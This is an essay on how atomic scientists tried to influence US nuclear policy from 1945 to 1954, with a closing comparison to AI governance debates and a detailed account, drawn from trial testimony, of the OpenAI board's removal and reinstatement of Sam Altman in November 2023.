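Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic bombs seriously. He feared, wrongly, that Germany would build one first. By spring 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard, then chief physicist at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, began to ask what purpose the bomb still served.

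Szilard says in his *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow helped edit from tapes he made years later, that secrecy left him nobody to approach between the project's chiefs and the president. He arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt, who had passed on messages before, but President Roosevelt died on 12 April. Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but none who could reach Truman, so he looked for somebody on the project from Kansas City, where Truman had started in politics. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him on to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

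This was resourceful, but Szilard didn't know what Byrnes's role was. He wondered whether Byrnes would run uranium research after the war. In fact, Truman was about to make him secretary of state. Byrnes was also the president's personal representative on the Interim Committee, a secret group advising on the bomb. He had been a congressman, senator, Supreme Court justice and a wartime official so powerful that some called him "Assistant President", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James F. Byrnes*.

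Szilard warned Byrnes that using the bomb, or even testing it, would reveal that it worked and might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Byrnes answered that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had told him Russia had no uranium. Byrnes also asked how anyone would get research money from Congress without showing results for the two billion dollars already spent. He thought a display of American power might make the Russians easier to manage in eastern Europe, and reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that such a display would help, and he wasn't inclined to worry about Hungary when an arms race might destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union.

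Szilard was right about the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But he had misjudged what Byrnes cared about, and Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy had put him off. A more tactful physicist might have left a better impression but probably would not have changed the outcome, since Byrnes wanted to use the bomb for reasons that had little to do with physics.

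### The Franck Report

The Interim Committee met on 31 May and 1 June. Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired it, and a Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. At Byrnes's suggestion, the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

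Ten days later a committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report against doing this. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States couldn't keep its lead for long. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and a country as large as Russia was bound to have uranium. American industry could produce more bombs than anyone else's, but a larger stockpile wouldn't protect American cities from a surprise attack. The only real protection was an international agreement.

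The argument then had two cases, and both were reasons not to bomb Japan yet. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust the agreement depended on, so the United States should first show the bomb to the other allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, the country should avoid revealing the bomb for as long as it could, because the race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

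Much of the Franck Report's forecast proved correct. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four. The report was less accurate about American public opinion. It noted that Americans opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, and expressed certainty that people who understood the bomb would support all attempts to make its use impossible. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing.

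The report also went through unfavourable channels. Compton sent it to Stimson on 12 June and complained in a covering note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save, although it discusses them. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks Compton meant to weaken its effect. Stimson's department then asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion. The panel's four physicists had attended the meeting on 31 May, so they were judging their colleagues' objection to its outcome.

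It is unclear whether the Chicago group knew how late they were. The Department of Energy says Compton briefed the laboratory on the committee's conclusions on 2 June, but Byers believes he left out the advice to use the bomb immediately. If Byers is right, the group's timing was bad because Compton kept that advice from them, and they could not have learned of it by being shrewder.

### "No claim to special competence"

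The Panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration. Others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once and thought this would also improve the chances of preventing later wars. The Panel sided mostly with the second group, writing that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It then disclaimed any "special competence" in politics.

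The document is odd because its disclaimer comes straight after a political judgement. As physicists, the four could judge whether a bomb would go off over an island, but they had no expertise on whether seeing it would make the Japanese government surrender. They answered that question despite the disclaimer, and officials could now say that the scientists had considered a demonstration and rejected it.

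The Panel had also answered a different question from the one Franck's group raised, as von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*. Franck wanted to show the bomb to America's allies, to prepare for arms control after the war. The Panel asked whether a demonstration to Japan would end the war. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded within seconds and left no lasting evidence. A bomb on a forest near Tokyo would have flattened trees across three kilometres, and they think it might have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities.

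Even the Panel didn't get everything it wanted. It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on Japan but reduced the Panel's proposal to a mention of a new weapon at the coming Potsdam summit.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard concluded that he could no longer stop the bombing, and that scientists should at least put a moral objection on record. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Between 50 and 60 people in Chicago signed it, including the leading physicists, but hardly any chemists did. When Szilard asked why, the chemists told him that the only question was which course would save more lives. He had heard that kind of reasoning in Germany in the early 1930s, when colleagues explained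 that opposing the Nazis would do no good and that they would only lose their influence.

Szilard (1945) softened the text of *A Petition to the President of the United States* to win more support. In the softened version, he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

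At Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, scientists readily signed Szilard's petition until the military stopped them. At Los Alamos, where the bombs were being put together, nobody circulated it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Edward Teller had meant to, but he later said that Oppenheimer had persuaded him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller gave a different reason in his letter to Szilard that July, writing that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

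Compton, meanwhile, asked Farrington Daniels, another of the laboratory's managers, to poll the Chicago staff. About two-thirds of those eligible voted, 150 people in all. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported their choices:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender fastest, at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
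| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could find support in these figures. Some 83% wanted a demonstration of some kind before or instead of full use, far from what the Interim Committee had recommended. But 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full use. The most popular answer was also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a forest or a naval base. Compton told the Army that this answer matched his own preference.

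Szilard wanted to get the petition to Truman privately. Franck and others would sign only if it went through official channels, and he gave in. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July. Nichols delivered it to Groves the next day, and Groves kept it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference. An official on the Interim Committee's staff later explained that "no useful purpose would be served" by forwarding it, because the proper authorities had already settled the matter.

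Franck's faith in official channels looks naive, and Szilard thought so at the time. Szilard had good reason to be wary of the Army. On 4 July Groves had written to Lindemann, Churchill's adviser and Szilard's former employer, seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces the letter). In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled being warned early on that Szilard wanted "this project to be turned over to the scientists". After the war somebody drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important".

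Faster delivery of the petition probably wouldn't have mattered, though. On 26 July the Allies published their terms at Potsdam, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and Japan's prime minister dismissed the terms. They were vague about the emperor and didn't mention an atomic bomb, but a president who had read the petition could still have told himself that he had done most of what it asked.

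### Whether any advice could have stopped the bomb

Historians still disagree about how far the use of the bomb was an open decision that scientists could have influenced. Burr (2005) summarizes their positions in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice among several diplomatic and military options. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt, that the United States would use the bomb when it was ready. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans".

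There is also dispute over whether the bombs were necessary. The official US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 without them. Von Hippel and Yoshida agree with historians who think the Soviet attack in Manchuria affected Japan's leaders more than the bombs did. Szilard said in 1960 that a demonstration had never been the real issue, because the United States could have negotiated. If he was right, much of the Franck Report dealt with the wrong alternative, a demonstration.

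The attempts of better-placed people are more useful for judging the scientists' skill. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist alive after Einstein, urged both Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and prepare for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, Churchill was furious, and that September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June 1945 that Japan ought to have two or three days' warning, but it made no difference. Stimson wanted to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, but Byrnes had that assurance removed from the Potsdam terms.

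An experienced official with a seat on the committee couldn't get even a short warning issued, and Stimson, the secretary of war, couldn't get a sentence added, so a shrewder group of Chicago physicists would almost certainly have failed too. The choice of target was more open to influence, and Stimson removed Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list even though Groves had wanted it. But Stimson had the authority to do that, and no one consulted the Chicago scientists about targets.

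### Beating the May–Johnson bill

After Japan surrendered, the Army asked the scientists not to discuss the bomb in public. Most complied because they assumed that publicity might upset talks with other countries. The physicist Samuel Allison said that if wartime secrecy continued, he would give up atomic energy and study the colour of butterflies. Nichols flew to Chicago to ask for patience, saying that a bill was on its way and everyone would have a chance to testify.

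The War Department's bill, named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Military officers could have run the commission, and many scientists expected it to keep their research secret. May's committee held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only supporters. The same day, Compton told the Chicago staff that the Army had wanted them to keep quiet because it hoped to pass the bill without "unnecessary discussions", and Szilard was furious.

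This time Szilard and his colleagues got professional help. Edward Levi of the University of Chicago's law school had read the bill and told them it was terrible. In Washington, Szilard and the physicist Edward Condon went to Robert Lamb, who advised a large federation of trade unions on legislation. They were uneasy about involving the unions, but Szilard thought nobody knew Congress better. Lamb sent them to two sympathetic congressmen, one of them a member of May's committee. So many people in Washington wanted to meet the scientists that they made cabinet members wait one day for an appointment, senators two days and congressmen three.

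They learned from these visits that the War Department's bill had little support elsewhere in the government, although Truman had endorsed it. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, complained that the War Department had left him the text for half a day and then taken it away. The Navy had no particular view. James Newman, whose office was supposed to steer the bill through Congress, didn't like it either.

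May reopened the hearings for one more day, and Szilard worked through the night on his testimony. Scientists at the four main project sites also joined the campaign, agreeing to send representatives to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society (APS). TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists had enormous prestige, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of them as "awesome creatures".

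The scientists were divided over the May-Johnson bill. Bush and Conant, who had run wartime science, testified for it alongside Groves. According to *The May-Johnson Bill*, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Asked whether he supported it, Oppenheimer replied that Bush and Conant did and that he had a high regard for both. Szilard noticed that the congressmen took this for a yes and the physicists in the audience took it for a no. Most of the people who defeated the bill were less eminent staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

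The scientists never persuaded May's committee, but they didn't need to, because the bill stalled in the House Rules Committee and never reached a vote. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Brien McMahon, an ambitious new senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy with himself as chairman, and introduced a replacement bill on 20 December.

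### What the McMahon Act gave and withheld

Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It met the scientists' main demand by putting atomic energy under an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians. Groves had objected that the bill gave the military too small a role and that eminent people wouldn't serve full-time (*The McMahon Bill*). The act also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, who could advise the commissioners but not overrule them.

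The scientists did much worse on secrecy. McMahon's first version of the bill had encouraged the spread of technical information. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress rewrote a section on disseminating information so that it controlled information instead. The final act gave the commission unprecedented power over nuclear science, stopped the transfer of the technology to other countries, including Britain, and required the FBI to investigate any scientist who wanted access to the commission's secrets, as *United States Atomic Energy Commission* explains. It also gave the armed forces their own committee to monitor the commission's military work.

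The scientists' larger hope was international control, which also failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By then the scientists had plenty of public attention and influential friends in Washington, but these gave them little sway over Stalin.

In 1947 Szilard asked the attorney general for permission to write to Stalin, didn't get it, and published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead. *To Stalin* suggested that the Soviet leader speak directly to the American people, perhaps once a month, and offer them a complete postwar settlement. The magazine's editors expected readers to accuse Szilard of "great naivete", and replied that he knew his chances were very small. He had helped to outmanoeuvre the War Department two years earlier, when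 he was no cleverer but had Robert Lamb to tell him which congressman to see.

### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, set off an argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five atomic energy commissioners, pressed for an all-out effort, as did Teller and Lawrence. At the end of October the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to give its opinion.

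In October 1949, the eight members present at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that the programme would take materials away from ordinary atomic bombs and that the weapon's only real use would be to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Six of them wanted the United States never to build it, and hoped to limit war by setting an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but tied American restraint to a pledge by other countries not to develop one.

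Three of the five commissioners agreed with their advisers. Truman then referred the question to Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed building the weapon, and to the secretaries of state and defense. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer and reportedly asked afterwards how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'". The three men took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided to go ahead.

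The scientists had made a mistake in how they argued. They needed Acheson's support most, and the majority gave him a reason he thought absurd when Fermi and Rabi had a more practical one. McGeorge Bundy, a historian of nuclear policy who had served in the White House, later thought Truman should at least have explored an agreement not to test. But the military chiefs wanted the weapon, and so did McMahon, who had been the scientists' great ally in 1946 and now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. A better argument might have won a few months' delay or an approach to Moscow, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the bomb. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

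Secrecy also hurt the advisers, because they couldn't take their case to newspapers or churches as the campaigners of 1945 had. The public learned of the debate that November largely because Edwin Johnson, the senator whose name was on the defeated bill, mentioned the weapon on television. On 4 February 1950, four days after Truman decided to develop the weapon, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly urged the United States never to use it first.

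### The Oppenheimer hearing

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. He disagreed with Oppenheimer about the hydrogen bomb and much else, and disliked him personally, partly because Oppenheimer had mocked one of his opinions in front of a congressional committee. That November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated.

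Strauss gave Oppenheimer the choice of resigning as a consultant or facing charges, and Oppenheimer asked for a hearing. The charges covered his left-wing friends of the 1930s and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Strauss helped choose the three board members who would judge Oppenheimer and the lawyer who would question him. The FBI recorded Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

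In May 1954 the board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The dissenter, Ward Evans, was a chemist and the board's only scientist. On 29 June, the day before the clearance was due to expire, the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with Strauss in the majority. The commission's only scientist, the physicist Henry Smyth, cast the dissenting vote.

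Oppenheimer had made Strauss's effort against him easier. In 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets, and when the lawyer asked him why, he said he had been an idiot. He could have resigned quietly and avoided the humiliation, but the government would still have lost his advice, which is what Strauss wanted. The security investigation that Strauss used against him was part of the law that scientists had fought for in 1946.

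Scientists got some revenge in 1959, when the Senate refused, by 49 votes to 46, to confirm Strauss as commerce secretary. The physicist David Hill, who had signed Szilard's petition, testified against him. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision against Oppenheimer because the process had been unfair.

### What differed between the three

| | Use of the bomb, 1945 | May–Johnson bill, 1945–46 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–54 |
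|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Almost complete | Public bill and hearings | Secret advice, then leaks; closed hearing |
| Timing | Mostly after the Interim Committee had advised | Before any vote in the House | Before Truman's decision |
| Allies | Very few, such as Bard | Cabinet members, a union adviser, McMahon, the press | Three of five commissioners |
| Unity | Split between Chicago and the Panel | Split between senior scientists and staff | Committee unanimous, but Teller and Lawrence opposed it |
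| Formal authority | None for the Chicago staff; the Panel advised | None | A legal right to advise, but not to decide |
| Result | Lost | Won, except on secrecy | Lost |

The scientists won in 1945–46 without any formal authority and lost in 1949, when they had the most, so formal authority doesn't explain the results. Unity doesn't explain them either, since Bush, Conant and Groves opposed the winning campaign. The scientists also lost in 1949 despite good timing.

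Openness and allies fit the outcomes better, and they are connected, because people can't join a campaign they haven't heard of. But the scientists were also asking for different things. In 1945 and 1949 they wanted the United States to give up using or building a weapon that its leaders thought it needed. In between, they wanted civilians rather than soldiers to own it, which politicians who feared Stalin could readily support because it would not reduce the country's supply of bombs. The scientists would probably have lost the fight over the May–Johnson bill if it had been debated in secret, but given how Americans felt about Hiroshima, even a public debate might well not have won them the argument over the hydrogen bomb.

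Skill mattered in the autumn of 1945. Without Levi, Lamb and the weekly visits to senators, the bill might have passed within weeks. The structural explanation accounts for the two defeats, but it explains the victory only if we add that a divided government gives skilful people a chance.

### The nuclear analogy in writing on AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace examines Szilard's prewar attempts to keep fission research secret and to alert governments, and finds limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated even Los Alamos, and concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy damages an organisation's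 ability to think things through. Events in the summer of 1945 support this argument, since Groves's secrecy rules kept most of the project's staff from knowing enough to object.

Zaidi and Dafoe also think the shock of the bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable, including international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities. That seems right, although the proposals failed. Critics of the comparison with AI reply that AI is a general technology with thousands of uses, and that private companies rather than governments develop most of it. Hatz answers that these differences can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI.

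John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, draws a more hopeful lesson in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. He thinks the atomic scientists left a model for AI developers, because they warned the public and insisted that civilians should decide openly. He is persuasive about their sense of duty, but the success he relies on is the act of 1946. The scientists had a chance to shape it because the War Department needed Congress to pass a law, and opponents only had to stall the department's bill in committee. AI companies can train and sell models without a new law, so researchers who want to restrain them usually have to get one passed, which is much harder. Researchers would have the easier task of blocking a bill when it would override existing rules, as the Senate's draft of September 2026 would do to state AI laws. They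 could then do what Szilard did and find out which committee the bill has to get through.

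## The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

The atomic scientists could advise, petition and lobby, but somebody else always had the right to decide. OpenAI's board, which included Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in AI, had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so. Altman was later reinstated, so formal authority was not enough for a leading scientist and an independent board to get their way.

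Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which failed in May 2026 but put most of the main participants under oath. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 and testified at the trial seven months later. He had reasons to favor the company. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But much of his testimony embarrassed Altman, and some of it embarrassed Sutskever himself, so his account is probably fairly honest.

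### The directors and their complaint

The board had six members that November, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to remove Altman, and OpenAI (2023) listed them in its announcement: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Of these four, only Sutskever belonged to OpenAI's technical staff. The other three were outside directors and held no equity in the company.

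Toner testified that no single event led to the decision. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives a more serious example. Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

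Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he admitted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release. That is a reasonable defence of the ChatGPT launch, which few people expected to matter so much, but it wouldn't excuse misreporting safety approvals, if he did that.

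### A year of waiting

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He didn't call this planning, because for most of that time "it didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

He then talked only to the three independent directors. At their request, most likely D'Angelo's, he collected his evidence in a 52-page memo, which he sent as a disappearing email so that it wouldn't leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

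So Sutskever did have some political awareness. He knew that he needed a board majority, waited until he had one and kept Altman from finding out.

Sutskever's evidence was weaker than his tactics. He opened his memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, and he recalled that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He also wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of a safety review, but he hadn't spoken to Kwon either.

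Like Lindemann, Sutskever was better at manoeuvring than at checking his facts. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, he said "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain employees, but he never discussed with the directors whether they should. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

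The four directors were also not a cohesive team. Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as criticising OpenAI and praising its rival Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

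### Five days in November

GeekWire's documents, together with the testimony, give a fairly full account of what happened next:

- Thursday 16 November: The four directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day.
- Friday 17 November: They told Altman at noon, California time, and OpenAI announced it immediately. They also removed Brockman from the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard from Murati ten to fifteen minutes before Altman did. By night Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned.
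- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. That day or the next, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about this. The other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.
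- Sunday 19 November: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.
- Monday 20 November: Employees threatened to join Microsoft unless every director resigned. More than 500 of about 700 had signed the letter when Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported on it, and the final count was 738 of 770. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
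- Tuesday 21 November: Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed who should sit on a new board, while Shear talked to the remaining directors. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then to reinstate him. At the trial, he explained the second vote by saying that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (quoted in Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

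### Why the staff's power worked against the board

Hagey had reported that Sutskever expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". When the lawyer asked why, he said, "That's what I thought." According to Reuters, he also avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan to employ everyone.

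Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had prepared for what Snow called closed politics, in which four of the board's six votes would have settled the matter. But OpenAI had hundreds of employees who were very hard to replace, and Altman could appeal to them. They used their leverage to bring back an executive whom Sutskever had tried to remove, whereas people who want researchers to have more say usually imagine them using it to restrain executives.

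Money was one reason, since many employees had been promised stakes in a company that suddenly seemed about to collapse. Microsoft calculated that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, or more than $30 million per employee. The independent directors had no equity to lose. That made them better guardians of the mission, but it may also have made it harder for them to imagine how the news would feel to someone whose house deposit was in OpenAI shares.

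Employees were also loyal to Altman and Brockman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted the two men to say they would resign.

The board made this worse by hardly explaining itself. It announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and gave no example. The employees who signed the letter complained that they had seen no evidence of wrongdoing. The board's silence also let others supply the explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that the early investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and to which Toner had ties.

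Some of the directors' statements did more harm than saying nothing would have. In a meeting with the directors, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the board's duty was to see that AI benefited humanity, and in some circumstances closing the company could do that. Sutskever agreed that such circumstances could exist, but thought the situation in November 2023 was nothing like them. Toner was also talking to people who had spent years building the company, and the staff letter then accused the board of being willing to destroy it.

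People who resign over a principle normally lose their salary, their colleagues and their unvested shares, so managers can often ignore the threat. After Microsoft's offer, OpenAI's employees could expect to keep nearly all of these and go on working for Altman. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman far more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

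No one can tell from the number of signatures which of these reasons mattered most, or how many people signed with enthusiasm. Once most of a team had threatened to leave for Microsoft, the others had little reason to stay. Even Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter.

### What Microsoft could and couldn't do

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the company. Its investment gave it a right to approve certain major decisions, including mergers, so the directors would presumably have needed its consent to merge with Anthropic. But they could dismiss Altman without its consent, and they did so without consulting it.

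Nadella was annoyed about that. He thought a director should have called him first, and he couldn't get a clear explanation afterwards. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he told the jury (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He suspected jealousy had something to do with it. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

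By Tuesday Nadella was helping to choose OpenAI's next directors. Altman texted him names, and he and Scott approved or rejected them. Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one. Nadella testified that he objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors (GeekWire reported the names, which the court had previously kept secret). He pointed out that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. It had the legal right to, but by then it was trying to prevent nearly all of OpenAI's employees from moving to Microsoft. He mostly suggested business leaders, and told the court that he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

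The old directors were under pressure to resign quickly. In *Fire Squad*, Al-Sibai quotes Toner as saying that a company lawyer claimed they were legally required to resign immediately, because they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart.

Still, only the existing directors could appoint their successors, so Altman had to bargain with them. He returned as chief executive but at first had no seat on the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, were to look into the dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers. Altman told Microsoft's executives "it's bullshit" but said he would accept the terms.

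### Whether a shrewder board would have won

Several of the board's mistakes look avoidable. The directors could have interviewed a few of the people Sutskever named, or hired a law firm to do it. They could have prepared a list of specific incidents for the staff meeting on Friday afternoon. They could also have called Nadella with an explanation before he heard the news from Murati.

Above all, the directors could have made sure they had Murati's support. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", but also that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would collapse (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever had some reason to expect her support, since he said they had discussed removing Altman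 "for a long time". But complaining to a colleague about your boss is not the same as agreeing to replace him, and the directors gave her less than a day to prepare. Three days after the dismissal, she signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

The directors had a good reason to keep quiet until noon on Friday, because each extra person they consulted might have told Altman, and they believed he would stop them if he found out. After that, Altman already knew, so their silence only kept information from the employees, whose support the board needed. Lawyers may have advised the directors to say little, but in that case the directors should have found out that they couldn't explain their decision before they made it.

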